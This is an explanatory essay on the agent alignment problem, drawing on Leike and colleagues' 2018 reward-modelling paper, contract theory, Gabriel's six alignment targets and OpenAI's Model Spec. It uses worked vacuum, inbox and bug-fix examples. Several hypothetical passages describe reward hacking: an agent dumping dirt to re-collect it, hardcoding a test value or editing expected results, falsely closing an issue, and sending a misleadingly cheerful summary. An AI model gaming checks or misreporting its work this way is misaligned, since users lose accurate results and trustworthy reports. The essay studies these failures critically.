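# The agent alignment problem: working out what a user wants when a task has no ready-made reward

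## The problem and the terms it needs

The agent alignment problem is the problem of getting a computer system that acts on someone's behalf to do what that person wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts it as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" The paper starts from the games on which researchers then tested their programs. An Atari game keeps a score, and a game of Go has a winner. Researchers can use these results to check whether a change to a learning program helped, and the program can learn from them too. Email, food orders, software engineering and running a business have no such built-in measure, so the program has to learn what counts as success from the user, directly or indirectly.

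An agent could learn without a score by copying what people already do, but even a perfect copy would do no better than the people it copied. Leike and colleagues wanted agents that could find solutions like Move 37, a surprising winning move by the Go program AlphaGo. They also wanted to avoid solutions like that of a program in a boat-racing game, which circled for points instead of racing. The slides for *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019) show the two examples side by side. Both solutions scored well and surprised the people who had set the task, but only Move 37 gave those people what they wanted, and the score does not record that difference.

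### The terms, with a vacuum cleaner as the example

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the terms. Its owner, the *user*, goes out and wants the living room clean by the evening. The *agent* is the program that steers the robot. More generally, an agent is any system that takes a series of actions in an environment. Today it is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, with access to tools such as a web browser. The robot's *environment* is the room, including the furniture, the dirt and the cat. Its *actions* are driving, turning, switching on the suction and emptying the bin. After each action the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or a reading from a dirt sensor. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far.

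*Reinforcement learning* is a way to find a good policy by trial and error. Somebody chooses a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody has to work out the route around the sofa, but somebody has to turn the owner's *intention*, what she wants the task to achieve, into a number. She wants a clean floor, but she also wants the earring she lost last week kept out of the dust bag and the cat left in peace. These last two are *unstated requirements*, conditions that the finished work must meet but that the instruction "clean the living room" leaves out. An instruction can also be *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves open something the agent must know to do the job as intended, such as which of two living rooms she means.

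A designer who cannot program the intention uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for it. For a cleaning robot, the amount of dirt collected looks like a reasonable proxy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which the best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Suppose the room holds ten crumbs worth one point each, and that picking up a crumb or emptying the bin takes one step. A robot that cleans the room and stops earns 10 points, however much time is left. A robot that empties its bin onto the floor after every tenth crumb earns 10 points every 11 steps, or 1,000 points in 1,100 steps. A good learning method will find the dumping policy, so a poor method that misses it may leave the floor cleaner.

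The dumping routine is an example of *reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, in which the agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intention. It is also a *degenerate solution*, one that scores high but that the person who set the task would reject on seeing how the agent reached it. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the reward function itself gives points for the wrong thing, as with the crumbs. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. If the owner instead gave a point for every minute in which the camera detects no dirt, a robot that parked with its camera against the wall would be tampering, because it would spoil the observations the reward depends on. A more accurate reward function fixes gaming, at least in principle, while tampering may require better protection of the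 software and hardware.

The proxy and the user's intention sometimes coincide. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two and gives mathematics as the exceptional case in which the gap can close. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a valid proof is what the user asked for. A proof checker is a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an agent's work and returns a verdict usable as a reward. Software tests are weaker verifiers. An agent told to speed up some code may write a version that passes every test supplied but fails on an input that no test covers. The paper adds that this need not involve deception. The agent may have exploited a weakness in the tests or merely failed to generalise beyond them, and the faulty code alone often will not show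 which.

### The 2018 formulation

Leike and colleagues (2018) treat agent alignment as a sequential decision problem. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, building up a history hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). Its policy π(a | hₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action given that history. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward rₜ at every step and looks for the policy with the highest average reward, or with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leike and colleagues leave out rₜ, so the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process without a reward function. What happens next depends on the current state of the world and the agent's action, the agent sees only part of that state, and nothing in the model marks one outcome as better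 than another.

Instead of a reward, the user and agent have a channel between them called the "interaction protocol". The user may demonstrate the task, score the results, say which of two attempts she prefers, or write down an objective. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave the form open, so reinforcement learning becomes the special case in which the user supplies a reward function. A solution is a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. They note that the environment alone does not determine this policy. For example, two families may own identical flats and identical robots, but only one may want the toy bricks left on the rug where the children put them. The robot cannot learn which family it is working for by exploring the flat.

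Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, and a policy that is optimal under this reward will produce histories in H. The argument has limited practical use, because anyone who could write down H would already have solved the problem. Leike and colleagues say it remains open whether a model can represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalise it correctly, and whether an agent trained on it will come close enough to H. They propose reward modelling, which learns the reward function from the user's feedback.

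Because the definition concerns behaviour, a robot fails to meet it whether it disregards its owner's wishes or tries to follow them and falls down the stairs. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call the 2018 question the behaviour alignment problem and distinguish it from intent alignment, which requires only that the agent try to do what the human wants. Intent alignment is attractive because any remaining errors would be honest mistakes. But Kenton and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to express "trying" mathematically, and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions.

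That difficulty remains. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety, gives the field's working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) offers an intermediate definition for agents that operate a computer. An action counts as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not somebody else's, if it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and if an observer can reasonably interpret it as contributing to the intended task. An aligned action may still be inefficient or fail.

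The question is much older than 2018. Leike and colleagues trace it back to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (1942), which Asimov presented in a story about their flaws. The early technical authors they name include Wiener (1960), Etzioni and Weld (1994) and Omohundro (2008). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. The philosophers they cite are Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They attribute the first formal treatment to Dewey (2011), whose *Learning What to Value* defined agents that learn an initially unknown utility function from evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refined this into a game in which only the human knows the reward, and Everitt and Hutter (2018) classified the sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning agents in *The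 Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*.

### Two assumptions

The 2018 research programme assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues observe that most people manage to work out what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled pictures, has already coped with concepts that resist definition, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some intentions may have no crisp formal statement and so can be captured only by learning. The researchers admit that learned models do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and that an adversary can fool such models with small changes to the input, but they do not think this contradicts the assumption. An agent in training searches for outcomes that the learned model of the user rates highly, and some of those ratings will be wrong. The comparison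 with cats and dogs is therefore limited, since photographs do not change in response to what the classifier has learned.

Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. The owner of the vacuum cleaner could not program its route, but she can see whether the floor is clean. If this assumption holds widely, users can train agents for tasks they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues compare this to a problem in computational complexity: finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They grant that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is about as hard as giving it, but they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

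The round trip is a favourable case because the person checking it can see the whole trip. When a floor looks clean, the owner still can't tell whether there is dirt under the rug. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for interaction between people and agents, gives a similar example. The message "Your flight is confirmed" shows that the agent has completed a booking, but not that the booking meets the user's constraints. Judging an outcome may therefore be easy only for someone who can see all of it, and on many tasks the user sees only what the agent reports.

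Both assumptions are empirical claims, so experiments can support them for some tasks and refute them for others. Leike and colleagues ran no new experiments on either, and they warn that the programme may fail. Most of the evidence dates from after 2018.

### What makes the problem harder, and what the statement leaves out

Agent alignment is harder when the task is more complex, because the agent must know more details of the user's intentions. It is also harder when the agent's actions have a wider reach, since an agent on the internet with a web browser can do more than a single robot arm. The room for unacceptable outcomes matters too. Choosing music for someone offers fewer ways to do damage than cleaning a room, and Leike and colleagues mention emails that a personal assistant should never write. A researcher can restart a simulation after a disaster but can't take back a sent email.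 These concerns have become more pressing since Leike and colleagues wrote. *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes agents, easily available to ordinary users, that can control a whole computer, often with broad access to private storage or email accounts.

The effect of the agent's capability is less clear. Leike and colleagues think that a stronger agent is more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, but may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent may get faster at gaming and tampering, leaving people less time to intervene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that a more capable agent can exploit subtler gaps in the proxy. These benefits and risks are compatible, because greater capability helps only when the reward matches the intention and otherwise does harm. This is why the stronger learner in the crumb example left the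 dirtier floor.

Leike and colleagues set aside the "preference payload", the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow, how to combine different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They consider only one agent and one user, and they maintain that their approach would work with any ethical outlook, given enough feedback. Kenton and colleagues are less sure that the technical work can proceed separately from these questions. The agent might be aligned with an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity, and the cost and reliability of the data vary by target, which affects the choice of method.

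Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adopted the 2018 aim for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They took intentions to include implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm, as well as explicit instructions. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, largely for requests that customers had submitted, so the person whose judgement shaped an answer was usually not the customer who had made the request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure aligned the models to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers.

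The problem may be hard to define even with one agent and one user, because the agent could change the user's situation. *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the work on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Wei Dai objected that people, too, are reliable only within a range of familiar situations, and that a very capable agent might change its user's surroundings until they were far outside that range. Leike replied that this was an obviously important problem but beyond the scope of the paper, which concentrated on what the team considered the hardest technical aspect. Wei Dai was not satisfied and offered an analogy in which the user is itself an AI, with sensible preferences over a narrow range of situations and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses beyond it. On a naive reading, an agent that optimised those preferences and ended up beyond the range would count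 as aligned, which many people would find unacceptable. The 2018 definition is clear enough to work with if the user's intentions are settled before the agent starts, but if the agent can change them, or bring the user into situations about which she has none, it is no longer obvious which policy would count as a solution.

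## Why email and software work have no ready-made reward

Email and software work produce plenty of numbers, but according to Leike and colleagues, they lack one that an agent could push as high as possible and still leave the user content. A mail program counts unread messages, and a test suite reports how many tests passed. Clearing an inbox and fixing a bug illustrate how an agent can improve these numbers without doing what the user wants.

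### An inbox of 40 messages

Suppose Nora, an architect who works alone, finds 40 messages on Monday morning. Fourteen are newsletters and promotions, and nine are automatic notices. Twelve are routine questions she could answer in a line or two. Three clients want decisions about money or dates. Her solicitor needs a signed form by five o'clock, and the last message, supposedly from her bank, is a fraud. She tells an agent with access to the account to deal with the inbox, and leaves for a building site.

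If the agent gets a point for each message that leaves the inbox, its best policy is to archive all 40. It earns 40 points in a second, and the solicitor never gets the form. An agent that did the job properly would answer the 12 questions, file the 23 newsletters and notices and leave five messages for Nora, so it would score only 35. If a designer instead gives the point only for messages that receive a reply, the agent sends "Thanks, noted" to everyone, including the fraudster, who now knows that somebody reads mail at this address. Rewarding an empty inbox at the end of each day also fails, because the agent can keep it empty with a filter that sends all new mail to a folder Nora never opens.

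Rewarding a shorter average time per reply goes wrong in a different way. A routine answer takes the agent one minute, while the solicitor's form, which it must find, fill in and send to Nora for her signature, takes 30. An agent that answers only the 12 routine questions averages one minute. If it also deals with the form, the average rises to 42/13, or about 3.2 minutes, so it loses reward for doing the most important job of the day. The designer could instead measure how long each message waits for an answer, but then the agent could cut the measured wait by instantly replying "I'll look into this and get back to you."

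A survey of the senders would use human judgement, but from the wrong people. The agent could please them all by agreeing to everything. It could grant a discount, promise two clients their drawings by Wednesday when Nora has time for only one set, send a builder the plans of somebody else's house because he asked, or give a fraudster Nora's account number.

Nora's own approval is the best of the four candidates, since the wishes at stake are hers. But she spent the day on a building site, so in the evening she rates the agent's account of its work. She may well rate "All done, nothing needs your attention" higher than an accurate report of a confused client and a missed form. The agent could instead ask for approval before every action, but by the twentieth request she would probably be pressing "yes" without reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its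 models should behave, gives this habit as a reason to avoid trivial confirmations.

Adding the four measures together does not solve the problem. An agent that instantly agrees to whatever each sender asks, archives all 40 messages and sends Nora a cheerful summary does well on every one. Combining measures helps when one covers something another leaves out, but none of these four covers whether Nora would accept what the agent wrote in her name.

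### A bug fix

Software looks more promising, because a computer can run the result. Suppose an online shop applies a 10% discount twice when a customer goes back a page. Two items at £30 each should cost £54 after the discount, but the shop charges £48.60. A developer records the problem as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix. She adds a test that expects £54 and asks an agent to fix the bug.

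If the reward is for passing tests, the agent can add a line that returns £54 whenever the total comes to £48.60. The new test and all the old ones pass, but a customer with three items in the basket still gets the discount twice. An agent with permission to edit the tests can simply change the expected price to £48.60. If the reward is for closing the issue, the agent can leave the code alone and mark the report as a duplicate or as impossible to reproduce. It can also stop the double discount by removing all discounts from the shop.

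Developers like small changes because they are easier to check, so a reward might also favour changing few lines. On that measure alone, an agent would score best by changing nothing. Combined with the tests, the measure favours the one-line special case over a real repair, which might move the calculation into another file and alter 35 lines. The special case also lets the agent close the issue, so it does well on all three measures.

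The tests are still more useful than anything in the inbox example, where an unread newsletter establishes nothing. A failing test for £54 shows that the work is unfinished, but a passing test covers only the inputs somebody thought to test. The developer also wants code that her colleagues can understand, gift cards that work as before, and no surprise bills for customers who have already paid too little. Maintainers, the people who look after a program over the years, weigh such things when deciding whether to accept a change, and researchers have measured how often they reject code that passes its tests.

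### Why the user cannot write the reward down

Nora and the developer could each pick the better of two attempts, but they couldn't turn that ability into a formula for a better reward. Leike and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the user understanding the task's purpose only implicitly. Nora knows how to write to the client who takes offence easily, and she can tell at once that a draft is wrong. If asked for the rule, though, she may offer something like "friendly, but not too friendly". The developer who rejects a fix as ugly may be no better at defining ugliness.

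Other conditions occur to the user only when the agent breaks them. Nora would never think to tell the agent not to attach an overdue invoice to a letter of condolence. She can try harder to foresee such cases, but she can only list conditions she has come across or can imagine, and an agent in training tries actions she won't have seen a sensible assistant try.

On Monday morning, she has not yet decided some of what she wants. One of the three clients asks whether she would take on a barn conversion, and she has no view until she knows the fee and has seen the site. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as parts of larger plans, which are typically partial and filled in as needed. An agent that works much faster than its user may therefore reach a decision before she has formed any intention about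 it. Similarly, programmers may not choose between a quick patch and a thorough rewrite until somebody has found the cause of the bug.

Even with perfect foresight, Nora would need too long to write the list. If she describes each message by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sender is a client and whether money is involved, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of message. With five possible actions for each kind, she has 5,120 values to set. At ten seconds each, that takes over 14 hours, and she could have done the job herself in a morning. Ten more facts would raise the number of kinds above a million. General rules shorten the list, but their exceptions soon make it long again.

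### Contracts have the same gaps

People who hire others have always had this problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment or supply contract. Economists call the ideal a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. It would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the aims of the principal, the person the agent works for, but hardly anyone can write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out terms that both sides would take for granted: the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

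Rewards have gaps for the same kinds of reasons that contracts do. People who draft contracts fail to think of some cases, decide that others are too unlikely to be worth drafting for, and leave out conditions that a court could not verify. Designers of rewards overlook side effects, run short of engineering time, and care about qualities that no known learning method can capture. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, so designers should aim for the best incomplete reward and stop treating each gap as someone's mistake.

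Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may agree to renegotiate, or rely on a court to fill in the missing term. A sensible employer would handle the barn conversion this way, by saying "Ask me when you know the fee." Similarly, the designer of an AI system can release it with a provisional reward and revise the reward later, but the agent may do harm in the meantime.

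Economists have also studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on two results from the 1990s. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because paying by scores draws effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults. The advice for AI is to weaken the reward for the measurable part, or even leave it out, when a strong reward would harm the rest of the work. In Nora's inbox, that would mean giving little or no reward for the number of messages cleared. But a teacher on a fixed salary has other reasons to teach, while reinforcement learning can't improve an agent's replies if no reward distinguishes good ones from bad ones.

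A more radical remedy is to "sell the firm" to the agent. An owner who keeps all the profit has a reason to care about everything that affects it, including things that no contract mentions. An AI system would similarly be rewarded for the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a program that labels photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for a larger network, more advertising revenue and less bad publicity, since labeling people offensively would worsen all three. Nora's agent could receive a share of her yearly profit, which would reflect the clients it loses through rudeness. But one morning's replies would barely change the total, and Nora wants more from her practice than profit.

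Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill those gaps from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an earlier example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will knock the vase over, while a human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk round it. She knows she could lose money or her reputation by breaking it, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten conditions *implied terms*. A temporary secretary in Nora's office would likewise keep one client's plans from another without being told to.

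A rule against breaking things would not capture these terms. If the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, the mover should sacrifice the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will harm them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents to predict how the community concerned would judge an action, and to weigh predicted disapproval against taking it. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need such outside norms. Language models learn from text in which people constantly judge one another's conduct, so today's agents start with far more of this knowledge than the box-carrying robot. Getting them to act on it is harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines and loss of reputation are difficult to transfer to a machine, and propose an artificial counterpart to guilt and shame. Without one, a model could describe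 exactly why sending out the plans is wrong while its training rewarded it for sending them.

### Six readings of "what the user wants"

"What the user wants" is ambiguous, so to fill a gap correctly, the agent must know which wishes to follow, and whose. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, and one email is enough to show how they differ. Late on Monday, Nora reads a message from Hale, a client who wants a fourth round of changes to his staircase drawings and does not expect to pay. She tells the agent, "Tell Hale no." The agent can search her old mail, her diary and her contract with Hale.

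| Target | The agent does what … | What Hale receives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | she tells it to do | An email consisting of the word "No" |
| Expressed intention | she means it to do | A polite refusal of free changes, worded to keep him as a client |
| Revealed preference | her behaviour suggests she prefers | An offer to make the changes free, because she refused him three times before and then did the work anyway |
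| Informed preference | she would want if she were rational and informed | An offer to make the changes at £80 an hour, which the contract allows and she has forgotten |
| Interest or well-being | is objectively best for her | The name of another architect, because she is working until midnight and this client is wearing her out |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or society defines this | A promise to correct the drawings free, because the gaps in the railing are her own mistake and a child could fall through |

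Hardly anyone defends the literal reading. Gabriel illustrates the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Leike and colleagues chose intention as the target, which avoids this problem, but intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful. Nora's intention is misinformed because she does not know that she could charge.

Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data already exist. But Nora may have given in three times because she likes to please Hale, or because she can't face an argument at midnight, and her mail fits both explanations. Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies, and that some revealed preferences harm the people who hold them or others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced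 AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, citing the example of someone who clicks on a link without benefiting from it.

An agent that followed Nora's informed preferences would correct her mistake about the contract, but it would have to work out what a better-informed Nora would choose, with nobody to confirm the answer. Even a rational and well-informed user may want to ruin a rival. Serving Nora's interests instead would rule out some self-harm, but the agent would then overrule her about her own working life. Gabriel also points out that an act such as theft can be in somebody's interest and still be wrong.

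Gabriel prefers to base alignment on moral principles that let users direct the system within limits, which raises the problem of who chooses the principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) also treats alignment with values as the eventual goal, but accepts that alignment with instructions and intentions may be an important step towards it.

For a single email, the six targets are closer together than they look in the table, because the agent can point out the £80 clause and the gaps in the railing to Nora before it sends anything, and then do as she decides. If she changes her mind, her intention has moved closer to her informed preference, and the decision is still hers. The conversation takes her a minute at midnight, and it happens only if the agent notices the clause and the gaps.

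### How developers tell a model to read a request

OpenAI's current guidance is similar. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values and called one of them, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions do not cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says that a faithful model has to understand what OpenAI, the application's developer and the user each want and value, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct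 their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the most direct passage on the difference between intention and informed preference. OpenAI rejects a model that only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, because it will fail in cases nobody foresaw. It also rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model may raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it must not treat its forecast of her later view as a decision she has already made. With Nora, it could mention the contract and the late hour, and would send the refusal if she still wanted to.

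OpenAI handles background knowledge in a similar way. In one example, a user asks for chicken pad thai for under $20, and an old order confirmation in their mail mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note about the allergy to the order. It considers it bad to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking. Infobae reports another example, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may assume that predictable hours still matter to them, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The complaint has some force, because the allergy suggests one course of action, whereas Nora's past behaviour, her instruction and her contract each suggest a different one.

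An earlier version of the document, from October 2025, includes an example about email. A user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete six months of old promotional mail. OpenAI approves of a reply that offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions, since the user can recover archived messages. It disapproves of a model that starts deleting right away. But the user said "delete", so the safe reply puts a requirement the user may have but didn't state (lose nothing that matters) ahead of an explicit instruction, and the user has to answer an extra message.

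The principle behind this example is that a model should control side effects and tell the user about them. OpenAI added the principle in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and at first no user could override it. The October 2026 revision made it a default that users can explicitly set aside. thezvi regrets the change, but it lets a user who is sure about deleting say so only once.

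In contract terms, the defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec are implied terms that have been written out. The 2025 version includes a very general one, that a model should normally assume its users' goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults are needed because the model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. It compares the Spec to a constitution with case law, because no set of written principles can anticipate every case. Writing the defaults down does not produce a reward. Before anyone could train a model to "use context proportionately" (a rough paraphrase of one new subsection), a person or program would have to judge whether a particular reply had done so.

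Anthropic also has a written constitution for its Claude models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says OpenAI's revision echoes Anthropic's approach, since both companies now publish the principles meant to guide their models. thezvi thinks the contrast between them has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still works with principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. These views are compatible, since the first is about publishing principles and the second is about what kind of principles they are. The difference would matter most for a request like Nora's. With rules, people can look up which instruction takes priority and which defaults apply, then criticise the rule if the result is bad. An approach based on character relies more on the model's judgement of each case, which may suit situations that no rule covers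 but is harder for a user to predict. Both approaches have to work through training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its document.

### Objections to the user's intention as the target

OpenAI's guidance leaves most decisions to the user, once she has had a chance to reflect. Wei Dai objected in 2018 that people are reliable judges only within a familiar range of situations. This objection applies to OpenAI's policy as much as to the research programme it first addressed. In the discussion under Vika's announcement, Leike conceded that the problem was important and added that anyone who puts a person in the loop must be confident that the person is aligned too, or at least that she notices when her judgement is unreliable and then asks for help or defers to some other process.

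Wei Dai still objected to leaving the matter out of a paper about one agent and one user, because even a single user can be unreliable and some of the remedies belong in the single-user case. But Wei Dai also offered a version of Leike's position that might make sense. In this version, researchers do not yet know how to align an agent even with a user they assume is safe, and work on this easier problem may produce tools for the full one. They should then say openly which problems would remain after success, so that alignment does not look easier than it is.

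This defence is strong on Nora's first Monday, when she knows her clients and can judge most of what the agent writes to them. It is weaker a year later, when the agent has handled nearly all her correspondence and she still approves its summaries but no longer remembers what she has promised to whom. The agent has brought her to a point where her approval no longer means much, and it did not need superhuman intelligence to do so.

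People also change their minds on their own. thezvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model follows the later instruction if the user explicitly cancels the earlier one, and otherwise checks first. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. More data about the user would not settle which intention counts, because both are real and they conflict. Somebody has to adopt a convention, and the 2018 definition does not supply one.

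*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. It rejects the "preferentist" approach behind most alignment work, which assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people. It proposes instead that a system should meet the normative standards of its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. An email agent would then have something like the professional duties of a good secretary. These would include keeping one client's plans from another, no matter who asked for them, and being honest with Hale even though Hale is not its user.

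*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this argument to existing training methods. When a paid rater picks the better of two answers, the rater is judging that the answer is good of its kind, not expressing the eventual user's preference. That fits the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, since most of the requests came from strangers. On this view, much current training already aims at a standard for assistants, although the people affected never negotiated it. The standard also stays fixed while users and the world change, because the data do not change with them.

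*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal answer to part of the objection: a reward function can encode any desired behaviour, including obedience to norms, though the reward may then have to depend on more than the current state of the world. The paper acknowledges that reward functions may not be the best way to express norms. Developers can therefore accept role standards and still use reinforcement learning, but they still have to decide what the reward should encode.

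A role cannot substitute for the user's intention, because a large part of a secretary's role is finding out what the employer wants. Even if stakeholders agreed on excellent standards for every email assistant, the agent could not learn from them whether Nora wants the barn conversion. The standards could settle what the agent owes to Hale and which of Nora's wishes it should refuse to carry out. Within those limits, the agent would still have to learn what she wants, so the agent alignment problem would remain unsolved.

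If this answer is right, doing what the user intends is not all we should want from an agent. Suppose Nora learns that the gaps in the railing are her own mistake and still says "Tell Hale no". An agent that only tells Hale no does what she intends, but any decent standard for the role would at least require it not to hide the danger from him. The 2018 definition, which doesn't address disobedience, gives no reason to warn Hale.

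## Formal models of inferring a goal and optimising a measure

To do what Nora wants, an email agent has to infer her wishes from what she says and does. Researchers have built mathematical models of this inference, and of what happens when an agent strongly optimises a measure that only partly matches the user's wishes. These models describe simplified worlds, but their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can check what each conclusion depends on.

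### An instruction as evidence

Suppose Nora tells her agent, "Clear out the old newsletters." She may want it to archive them (removing them from the inbox but keeping them searchable), delete them, or unsubscribe her so that no more arrive. Before she speaks, the agent assigns a *prior* probability of 0.5 to archiving and 0.25 to each of the other two intentions. It also estimates how likely she would be to choose these words under each intention, which statisticians call the *likelihood*. "Clear out" suits archiving and deleting equally well, but someone who wanted to unsubscribe would usually say so. The numbers in this example are invented.

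Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1. The results are the *posterior* probabilities.

| Intention | Prior | Likelihood of the phrase | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Delete | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Unsubscribe | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

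Her words have made unsubscribing less likely. Archiving is still exactly twice as likely as deleting, because the phrase fits both equally well.

To choose an action, the agent also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Deleting newsletters that Nora wanted to keep is far worse than archiving some that she wanted gone. Asking her subtracts 0.2 from the agent's score for the interruption, and the agent then does what she wants and scores 1.

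| Action | If she wants them archived | If she wants them deleted | If she wants to unsubscribe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −10 | 1 | 0.5 | −5.65 |
| Archive | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The expected value of deleting is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −5.65. Archiving is worth 0.84, slightly more than asking, which is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. If the agent can add the question to a message that Nora will read anyway, and the penalty for asking falls to 0.1, asking is worth 0.90 and becomes the better choice. Asking is better than archiving whenever the penalty is below 0.16, because knowing her intention for certain would raise the expected value from 0.84 to 1. If she gives the same instruction every month and her answer still holds, the gain from asking once exceeds the 0.2 penalty by the second month.

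Whether the agent should ask depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on how unsure it is. Suppose Nora has ruled out unsubscribing, and let p be the probability that she wants the newsletters deleted. Archiving is then worth 1 − 0.3p, deleting 11p − 10, and asking still 0.8. The agent should archive if p is below two-thirds, ask if p is between two-thirds and about 98%, and delete only if p is higher. At p = 0.5, where it is most uncertain, it should not ask, because archiving is tolerable whichever she wants. At p = 0.9 it should ask, because a 10% chance of deleting newsletters she wants to keep is too high.

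The calculation shows how to act on uncertainty about Nora's instruction, but its weakness is that somebody must first supply the payoffs. The −10 represents how much Nora would mind losing her newsletters, which is part of what the agent is trying to find out. An agent that used −0.5 instead would delete without asking at p = 0.9.

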